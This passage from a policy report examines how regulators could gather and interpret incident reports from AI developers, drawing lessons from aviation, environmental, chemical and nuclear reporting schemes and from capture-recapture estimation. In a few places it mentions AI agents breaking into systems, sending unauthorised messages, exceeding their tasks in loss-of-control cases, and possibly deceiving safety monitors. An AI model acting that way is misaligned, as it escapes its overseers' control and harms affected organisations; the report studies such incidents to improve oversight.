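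### Mandatory and voluntary reporting together in Europe

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff to report listed safety events, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national aviation authority. Anyone may report other events and hazards voluntarily. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and its final results normally within three months.

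The regulation protects people who file either kind of report. National authorities keep names out of their databases, and employers may not punish staff for mistakes revealed by a report. Governments may not start proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk.

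The European and American protections differ most when the authorities learn of a mistake from another source. The American waiver is useful in that case, because the pilot can produce the strip as proof of having filed a report. In Europe, pilots are protected from proceedings only if the report is the authorities' sole source. The American rule therefore gives people a stronger reason to report events that others might have seen. The European system can obtain an analysis by a company whose identity the authority knows, which NASA's system cannot.

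Wei and Heim argue that one system seldom serves both learning and accountability well, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator fails if reporters expect fines. The FAA has responded by running separate channels, at least eight of them for different groups of staff. European aviation pursues both goals in one system and relies on laws that limit how officials and employers may use the reports.

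### Close calls on the railways

The US Federal Railroad Administration adapted NASA's model for train crews and other rail workers, beginning with pilot sites in 2007. Employees send accounts of close calls to an outside body, which removes identifying details. A team of union, management and government representatives then looks for causes and recommends changes, so workers can see what their reports led to.

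In 2012, the agency published a midterm evaluation of one site. The railway there moved 31% more cars between incidents than before, so incidents per car fell by about 24%. Disciplinary cases also fell. Incidents per car is a better measure than incidents alone because traffic can change. The evidence is still weak because it comes from a single site that had agreed to take part, and a site that joins after a bad spell may improve without any help. But the evaluation measured accidents, not just the number of reports.

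### Firms that report their own violations to the EPA

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has waived the punitive part of a fine for a firm that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to stop it happening again. A firm that meets every condition except the systematic audit has that part cut by 75%. The EPA can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the law, so that firms don't profit from delaying compliance. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm, and gives no credit to a firm that reports a violation officials were already about to find.

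According to EPA, at least 200 companies disclosed potential violations at 950 facilities under its self-disclosure policy in fiscal year 1998. Firms have used the policy more to disclose breaches of reporting requirements than serious emissions, so a regulator who judged compliance from the disclosures would see many paperwork errors and few dangerous leaks. An EPA portal now processes the more routine disclosures automatically.

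*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance afterwards. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms, and Toffel and Short concluded that this was justified.

The findings in the 2008 version of the study were more qualified. On average, abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less frequent at facilities that committed to self-policing, and regulators scrutinised those facilities less. But when Toffel and Short separated the facilities by their past records, they found strong evidence of these effects at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse ones.

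Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A conscientious new manager might both disclose violations and improve a facility's compliance. Officials can still use disclosure to decide where to send inspectors if it predicts good conduct. To decide whether to make reluctant firms disclose, they need to know whether disclosure causes good conduct, which this study can't show. Most frontier developers also have too short a regulatory history to be classified as having clean or troubled records. Inspecting an AI firm less because it volunteered an incident would therefore be premature.

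### The amnesty for unreported chemical studies

Since 1 January 1977, US law has required chemical companies to tell the EPA immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk. Around 1990, the agency found in its enforcement cases that some companies had seen serious health effects in a study, weighed them against other evidence and wrongly decided that they had nothing to report. AI developers can make a similar private judgement under California's SB 53. Chemical companies complained that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing old files, which is essentially Polinsky and Shavell's argument about fines and testing.

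The EPA responded with a one-time offer in February 1991, set out in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up had to search its files and hand over every reportable study. It would pay fixed penalties:

| Type of study | Penalty per study | Studies needed to reach the $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in humans | $15,000 | 67 |
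| Any other | $6,000 | 167 |

Once a company reached the cap, reporting more studies did not increase its penalty. A company with 1,000 unreported animal studies would have paid an average of $1,000 for each. The cap was generous to the worst offenders, but it also removed their reason to stop searching their files partway through.

Under the agreement, the company also accepted that every study it submitted under the programme was a violation, gave up its right to a hearing and let the EPA count the studies against it if it broke the same rule again. A senior official had to certify the final report. Any reportable study the company left out remained subject to the ordinary penalties, and the EPA announced it would actively pursue companies that didn't join. In April 1991, the EPA allowed extensions for companies with large archives but urged them to send studies as they found them.

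By 1996 the EPA had settled with 123 companies under the amnesty, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. *Toxic Deception*, a book by the journalists Dan Fagin and Marianne Lavelle, puts the number of studies submitted at more than 10,000. From 1977 to December 2025, the EPA received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk, including those from the amnesty. If each study counted as one notice, the amnesty produced about two fifths of the total.

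In 14 years, the reporting duty had therefore failed to bring in thousands of studies held by firms that knew how to interpret them. The number probably overstates how many real dangers the firms had withheld, because a company that had reached the penalty cap could add doubtful studies without a further penalty, while leaving one out risked a full penalty. But the count also excludes studies held by companies that never joined and studies that participants judged not reportable.

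The amnesty didn't make voluntary reporting common. The EPA now expects about 552 compulsory notices a year from some 35 companies, but only five voluntary notices. Companies have told the EPA that they warned workers, changed labels or stopped production in response to the findings they reported, so the notices can lead to action even when the agency issues no new rule.

### What a handful of AI developers could copy

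None of these schemes varied its features one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the candour came from confidentiality and how much from the waived penalties. The chemical amnesty shows that reports don't always have to go to a body separate from the regulator. Companies sent their studies to the agency that fined them, presumably because they knew the penalty in advance and feared a larger one later. An AI regulator could make a similar offer for past incidents, with a fixed penalty for each, a cap on the total and a deadline. It would also have to specify how many old logs each firm must search, because otherwise firms could reduce their penalties by searching less.

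A recipient without enforcement powers looks more valuable for continuing reports of near misses, because each new report would otherwise give the regulator a reason to act. NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies that collect information on control incidents, do not regulate AI developers and could take the role NASA plays in aviation reporting. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use pilots' reports against them, but no equivalent rule protects AI developers that report control incidents. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines.

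Feedback is the easiest feature to copy because there are so few developers. Officials could reply to every report and tell each firm whether others had seen the same failure, which firms can't learn from their own logs.

Anonymity is much harder to provide for AI firms than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands of aviation workers, but an account of a single AI incident would often reveal which of the few frontier developers was involved. Publishing totals or lessons drawn from several firms would reveal less. Promising confidentiality would be more realistic. The recipient would know the firm's identity but could not disclose it or use the report for enforcement. This would require a law and a trustworthy office, but not a large pool of possible reporters.

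Frontier developers and their testing contractors employ thousands of people between them, so a scheme for employees would have a larger pool of possible reporters and make each one harder to identify. A report about an unusual test might still reveal the small team that ran it. Any employee might see an incident that managers overlook, and an outside channel would have given the OpenAI team that saw the unauthorised messages in May another way to report them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but NASA's system also takes accounts of ordinary mistakes and confusing signs. AI staff hold no licence that a regulator could suspend and mainly need protection from their employers, so the European aviation rule is a better model than the American waiver.

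NASA's practice of destroying the original reports would also suit AI badly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an AI agent, including its memory, the tools it used and its level of autonomy. The same details can expose a firm's secrets or its users' data, and the experts warned that attackers might target the reporting system. The recipient could hold a short account with few sensitive details while the firm kept the full logs under a legal duty to preserve them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for this. Pustozerova and colleagues point this out for slow-building attacks, and Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in.

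## Estimating the true number of incidents from incomplete reports

Some incidents will never reach the regulator, however well a scheme protects the people who report. To know whether AI is doing more harm than last year, officials have to estimate the number of incidents from the reports they hold. Many published figures are counts of reports presented as counts of harms.

### Why a raw count means little

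Three quantities multiply together to produce the number of reports:

reports = harm per use × amount of use × reporting rate

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports about chatbots in one year and 300 in the next. Over the same period, chatbot use doubles, and the share of incidents that firms report rises from 10% to 20% because they search their logs more thoroughly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
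|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Estimated harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 75 | × 0.75 |

The count tripled and the number of harms rose by half, but harm per conversation fell by a quarter. A health ministry would care most about the 500 extra harms, while an engineer testing a safeguard would care most about the lower rate.

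These results depend on the two reporting rates, which a regulator rarely knows. If the rate had stayed at 10%, the 300 reports would represent 3,000 harms, and harm per conversation would have risen by half. If the rate had risen only to 15%, harm per conversation would not have changed.

Documented AI incidents rose from 2023 to 2025, but AI use grew much faster. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites as evidence that documented harm is accelerating. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combined public incidents, lawsuits and AI firms' own enforcement figures into one index, and user numbers, computing volume and business spending into another. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use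 fell by about 80%. The fall was between 69% and 89% when any single data series was left out.

This index corrects for use but not for the reporting rate. An 80% fall in the share of incidents that became public would produce the same figures with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting grew, and call their conclusion directional, not definitive. In the one comparison within a single firm, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its users' messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection by OpenAI may have hidden a larger improvement.

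Automated driving is a rare case where a public count can be checked against compulsory reports. California requires companies that test these cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also used each series to classify every month by phase, such as "rapid expansion", and the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper, which makes the result more persuasive.

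### Comparing two lists

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many cases are missing from both of two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

Suppose a firm lists 40 incidents, an outside source lists 30, and 12 appear on both. The firm has caught 12 of the outside source's 30, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all incidents, its 40 must come from a total of

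40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together name 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

With small numbers this formula tends to give too high an answer, and it fails completely if no incident appears on both lists. Chapman's correction adds one to each figure and subtracts one at the end:

(41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97.

The usual margin of error around that estimate runs from about 65 to 129, so the method gives only a rough figure.

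*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared one hospital's records with the national database of drug reactions, sets out the conditions the method needs:

- every entry is a real case, and both lists define a case in the same way;
- both lists cover the same place and period, and no cases enter or leave the population;
- the researchers recognise every case that appears on both lists;
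- every case has the same chance of being caught;
- the lists are independent, so being on one makes a case no more likely to be on the other.

AI incidents are hard to match across lists. If the analyst misses three true matches, the overlap falls from 12 to 9 and the estimate rises to 133. Three false matches would lower the estimate to 80. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study in Yemen, warned of both errors because many people there share a name. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected, so an analyst could easily fail to match its entries with the victims' own reports.

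Lists of AI incidents will violate the last two conditions most often. Suppose that 200 incidents occur and the press covers half of them. The firm reports 60% of the publicised incidents, since it has little left to hide, and 10% of the others. The outside source finds 50% of the publicised incidents and 10% of the others. The lists then hold 70 and 60 incidents, with about 31 in common, and the estimate is about 135 instead of 200. Both sources are more likely to list publicised incidents, so the lists overlap more and each looks more complete than it is. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither source could have found, however many there are.

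The US Bureau of Justice Statistics tried to count killings by police using two government programmes to which police forces reported voluntarily. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) found 3,620 deaths on one list and 3,385 on the other over eight years. In total, 5,324 deaths were on at least one list, so 1,681 were on both. Multiplying the two lists' counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 7,290 deaths. After adjusting for violations of this method's assumptions, the paper estimated at least 7,427, of which 28% were on neither list.

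Ball and Lum, statisticians who estimate deaths in armed conflicts, called that estimate a bare minimum in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* (2015). Twenty-six states had relied only on the media to find cases for the first list, and a killing prominent enough to make the news was probably also more likely to reach the second list.

A second list can also include incidents taken from the first. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call a case "precaptured" if one source referred it to the other, and show that such referrals can seriously bias the estimate. In the example above, suppose that six of the 12 shared incidents reached the outside list only because the firm had announced them. Without those six, the outside source found 24 incidents independently, six of which the firm had also reported, and the estimate becomes 40 × 24 / 6 = 160. *The FlightFinder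 Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, abandoned capture-recapture because the dataset already included the two lists meant to serve as a check.

Dependence between lists can also make the estimate too high. If journalists concentrate on the incidents that firms conceal, the lists will overlap too little. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, strongly recommends using at least three lists, because analysts cannot tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. With three, analysts can model the dependence between pairs, but they still have to make an assumption about how all three interact.

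A third list helps most if it records something different. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on a computer system that kept a true count of agents' actions. In each run, the test shut down the components that carried two activity logs, and on average about 7% of the actions reached no log. An estimate from the two activity logs gave a 95% interval containing the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both. Adding a record of what the agents had changed raised this to 269. (Technical faults spoiled another 23 runs; counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

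Theodoro also simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that left no lasting change. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the output. To decide whether to trust the estimate, a regulator has to consider how the lists were produced. For a break-in by an AI agent, the victim's server records are a better second list than another log kept by the developer.

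### What the public databases can add

The two best-known public lists of AI incidents are compiled differently. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly as news articles, and human editors decide what to include. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in it, built from 5,866 submissions, more than four fifths of which came from 123 named contributors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

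The OECD monitor's larger total does not mean it has found six times as many harms. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news when a lawsuit begins may count as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues had to sift through 77 matches to find their three American self-harm cases for 2025.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Estimates of the scale of the problem would therefore differ widely depending on which source was used.

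The databases are most useful to a regulator for identifying incidents that a firm has not reported. They contain cases that victims, journalists or courts brought to light, and the regulator can ask the firm about each one. They are much weaker as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate, because they largely miss incidents inside a laboratory unless the firm announces them. Those cases are precaptured, meaning that they are in the database because the firm disclosed them. Using the two databases as the two lists would be worse still, because they draw on much the same news and would therefore give an estimate of the number of newsworthy incidents.

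Before using a database this way, officials should record how each incident became public and exclude those the firm disclosed first. They could add reports from hospitals, security companies and outside testers, or the reports California accepts from the public. These sources are also incomplete, but they are less likely to miss the same incidents as the firms' reports.

### Separate trends for harm and use

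Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for when nobody has two good lists, which is common. It compares two periods to test whether harm grew faster than use. If a source misses the same share of harms in both periods, the error cancels out, so a trend is easier to estimate than a total. But that share can change suddenly, as the burst of searching at AI firms in the summer of 2026 shows.

The analyst first writes a precise monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available:

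| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined, such as surveys and user numbers |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree or if their highest estimate is more than 100 times their lowest. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in use and in harm per use to place the harm in one of four categories. The harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is not falling, "mitigating" if harm per use is falling while use grows, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if neither trend is getting worse.

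The main case study estimated the number of American conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that successive models gave fewer undesired answers in such conversations. The researchers put the share of undesired answers at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots and to an estimated American audience that grew from 34 million weekly users in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

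| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell by about 44%, so the category is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. To account for uncertainty, the researchers assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation based on those assumptions gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

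Those weights probably understate how much the result depends on one company. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired answers, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends on OpenAI's own measurements of its models. OpenAI measured especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Other firms' chatbots, whose share of users grew from about 20% to 40%, may not have improved at the same pace. The result is still useful because the news databases could not have produced it. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms matching the same question rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries that described large numbers of cases.

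The researchers abstained on several other questions, including whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. The best source recorded 117 breaches at large firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. A less careful analyst could have used the same source to report a fall of more than half or a rise of 40%. But most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, and nobody had counted the attempted attacks. By abstaining, the researchers made clear that regulators need data on both.

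### What a regulator has to demand

Firms hold most of the missing figures, and four demands would supply them.

The first is exposure, by product and by period, in a unit that fits the harm. For self-harm, the unit is conversations about self-harm. General measures of use can mislead. Trout and colleagues point out that the volume of text AI models process has grown partly because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and because Google adds AI to its searches. Dividing incidents by that volume would make AI look safer than it is.

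Definitions also have to stay the same, or any change has to be visible in the data. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that crashes of automated cars fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, and rated the crash counts as highly reliable. But the federal reporting rule became narrower in June 2025, which may account for part of that fall. When a definition changes, firms should count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year.

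Firms must also describe how they detect incidents and tell the regulator when the method changes. Reports of killings by American police averaged 406 a year until the statistics bureau began searching the web for cases, then rose to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011. Banks and colleagues were able to attribute the increase to the new method only because they knew when it was introduced.

A firm can estimate how many harmful conversations its monitoring misses by checking a random sample of those its software did not flag. Suppose the software finds 2,000 harmful conversations among 10 million. Staff then read 10,000 of the remaining conversations, chosen at random, and find three harmful ones. That suggests the software missed about 3,000 and catches roughly 40%. With only three cases in the sample, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 600 to 8,800, and a larger sample would narrow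 the range. The regulator can then divide the firm's reported count by this estimated detection rate instead of a guessed one.

Finally, every firm with nothing to report has to file a nil return, although a zero is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Without nil returns, an analyst has to guess whether a firm that sent no report had no incidents. The estimate of 7,427 police killings was based on the assumption that forces sending no reports had no deaths. Assuming instead that they had as many as comparable forces raised the total to 9,937. Nil returns from those forces would have shown which assumption was closer to the truth.

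## Whether firms' reports understate rare catastrophes

Nobody has shown that an AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale that California's law describes, so a developer that reports no catastrophes is telling the truth. Regulators still need to know how likely one is. Firms send them records of events, such as a list of break-ins by AI agents, and assessments of risks that have not materialised, such as a statement that a new model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. An event record is wrong if the firm misses or withholds an event. A risk assessment can be wrong even if the firm has disclosed every event, because it depends on the scenarios, tests and assumptions the firm chose.

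### What ten quiet years show

The formula for the chance that nobody in a trial is harmed also gives the chance that firms go several years without a catastrophe. Time is measured in firm-years, so ten firm-years could be ten firms for one year or five firms for two.

| Annual risk per firm | Chance that ten firm-years pass without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
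| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

Suppose an official thinks a firm's annual risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. Ten firm-years without a catastrophe should raise the official's probability for the lower figure only from 50% to 52%, even though the higher figure implies ten times as many catastrophes.

By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the years without a catastrophe make an annual risk above about 26% per firm implausible. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years at five developers. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, which is unlikely because developers replace their models often and give agents more freedom each time.

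### Heavy tails

Even a complete record of past damage can make future damage look too small. Some quantities, such as people's heights, vary within narrow limits, so the largest value in a big sample hardly affects the average. Others have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are rare but make up much of the total. If, to use invented figures, AI incidents became five times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage, each tenfold step up in size would add twice as much total damage as the step before.

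| Damage per incident | Incidents out of 781 | Total damage | Expected number among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 625 | $0.6 billion | 80 |
| $10 million | 125 | $1.3 billion | 16 |
| $100 million | 25 | $2.5 billion | 3 |
| $1 billion | 5 | $5 billion | 0.6 |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion | 0.1 |

The largest incident causes just over half of all the damage, but there is an 88% chance that the first 100 incidents will not include one of that size. Without one, even if every firm reported everything, a regulator would calculate average damage of about $12 million per incident, when the true average is about $25 million.

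Wars follow a similar pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts since the year 1 that each had more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated that a war ten times as deadly is a little under five times as rare. If that pattern continued without limit, the average death toll would be infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the data to remove the upper limit, fitted a curve to the largest wars, and converted the result back to a world of 7.2 billion people. They call the resulting average the *shadow mean*. It is calculated from the whole curve, including wars larger than any so far.

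Cirillo and Taleb scaled each war's deaths to the modern population. For wars with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the average in the historical record was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. Their chapter in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a ratio of three or more.

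Long gaps between large wars also mislead people. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that some sixty years without such a war cannot show that these wars have become less likely, and that the data do not show they have become more likely either.

Nobody has enough data to say whether harm from AI has a tail this heavy. There is some reason to expect one, because a developer may run millions of copies of the same model and one flaw can affect them all at once. Until the evidence is better, a regulator should not use the average damage in past reports to estimate future damage.

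### The warning from Davis-Besse

If catastrophes are too rare to count, a regulator can study *precursors*, events that include some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. The nuclear industry has done this the longest, partly because it once ignored a precursor that its regulator knew about.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio cut the flow of water to a steam generator. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the water, apparently because a gauge showed the water level rising. Nobody was harmed, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

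The plant's report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is dated 7 October, less than two weeks after the incident. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also warned of the danger more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. Nobody told the other plants how their operators should respond.

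On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought it was shut and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours and the reactor core suffered severe damage. The presidential commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut the emergency water.

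Better reporting would not have prevented this accident, because the regulator had received a prompt report of the earlier event and failed to act on it. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, as a review group had recommended the year before.

### How the NRC scores a precursor

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

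1. Plants report every event that the law lists, such as the failure of a safety system.
2. A government laboratory checks each report against written criteria and sets aside about 85% of them.
3. For the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant, marks the failed equipment as failed, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core suffer damage.
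4. An event with a chance of at least one in a million counts as a precursor. At one in 10,000 it is "important", and at one in 1,000 it is "significant" and the NRC tells Congress.

Suppose a relief valve sticks open, and operators fail to close the backup valve one time in 10 and wrongly turn down the emergency pumps one time in 100. If core damage requires both errors and they are independent, its chance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. But operators who misread the gauge are likely to make both errors. If half of those who leave the valve open also turn down the pumps, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one in 20, which is 50 times as high.

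These figures are invented, but the NRC later gave the Davis-Besse incident the same score of one in 1,000, the lowest it counts as significant. More than two dozen events before Three Mile Island have higher scores on the NRC's list, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which scored 40%. An official who investigated only the ten highest-scoring events would have missed Davis-Besse, the one that most resembled the Three Mile Island accident.

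The first study covered about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, warned the NRC's licensing boards that this rate was much higher than earlier studies had suggested. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island. At 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the rate in Sattison (2004), *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, there would have been a 40% chance of no severe accident in 400 reactor-years, so the industry's clean record had been weak evidence that it was safe.

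In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983), then the NRC's research director, considered the programme's list of important events its most reliable result and the overall accident rate its least reliable. The rate is calculated by multiplying several estimates, and each step further from the actual events adds guesswork. He also noted that risk models handled operators' wrong actions badly, which is the weakness in the Davis-Besse calculation.

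According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, analysts studied 24 of the events, and nine were precursors. The NRC added a tenth from an inspection finding, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant for which the plant had filed no event report. Over the previous decade, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

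### Twelve near misses at AI firms

The same arithmetic can turn AI near misses into an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose that developers report 12 near misses in four years, and that each had a 0.5% chance of becoming a catastrophe. Then

12 × 0.005 = 0.06 expected catastrophes in four years, or 1.5% a year.

If firms reported only a fifth of their near misses, the true number was 60 rather than 12, and the expected number of catastrophes over the four years rises from 0.06 to 0.30, or 7.5% a year. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 94% if firms reported every near miss and 74% if they reported a fifth, so we can't tell from the absence of a catastrophe which is right.

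The 0.5% is a guess, and the estimate depends on it at least as much as on the reporting rate. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes per 100 years.

| Chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe | All near misses reported | One in five reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 75 |

The years without a catastrophe are evidence against the combination in one corner of this table. If there had been 60 near misses, each with a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the industry would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding one altogether, so a regulator could reasonably discard that combination.

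The calculation also assumes that the unreported near misses were no worse than the reported ones. If firms reported the 12 mild cases but withheld one that had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected total would be 0.16 instead of 0.06, or 4% a year instead of 1.5%. The NRC found that two precursors accounted for most of a decade's risk, which suggests that it is normal for one or two cases to make up most of the total.

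Nuclear analysts can calculate the chance that an event such as a leak will lead to core damage because they know the steps in between and plants regularly test their pumps and generators. Even so, in 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors but left another 53 potentially significant events unanalysed, because analysis was impractical or there was too little information.

AI regulators have much less information to work with. Experts disagree about which steps would lead to a catastrophe and how likely each one is, and most of the research is qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Safeguards may also fail together. A model that has learned to deceive one monitor may deceive a second built in the same way, so multiplying the monitors' failure rates would understate the risk, as with the two mistakes by the reactor operators.

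The known incidents are also an unusual sample. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 22 cases, of which 12 occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training or test environments that reached public services, and one in ordinary deployment. Some happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI attributed its agents' conduct partly to impossible tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a misconfigured prompt led an agent to treat its task as unsolvable. It is hard to say how often customers create such conditions, or how much further an agent would have gone with more access.

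A regulator can still follow Minogue's priorities and use near misses to find dangerous sequences of events before trying to calculate a rate. For each report, officials could ask what stopped the event and which safeguards remained. If a monitor ended the session just before an agent logged in to an outside server, they should ask what would have happened without the monitor. If nothing else would have stopped the agent, the case deserves attention whether its chance of becoming a catastrophe was 0.05% or 5%.

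### Firms' assessments of their own risk

The NRC's analysts do their own calculations from the plants' reports. AI developers mostly assess their own models, and a developer that rates a model as dangerous may have to delay its release or pay for stronger safeguards. Banks have a similar incentive to report low risk, and economists have measured the effect of that incentive.

Regulators set a bank's capital requirement partly from the bank's own estimate of its trading risk, usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, but anyone with its daily results can count how often losses exceeded the estimate. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times.

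Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that a bank's losses exceeded its own estimates substantially more often in the quarter after its equity capital fell, when reporting its risk accurately would have cost it most. Under-reporting was especially common at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate figures. They tested whether the incentive caused the under-reporting by using a point in the international capital rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and the results supported a causal link.

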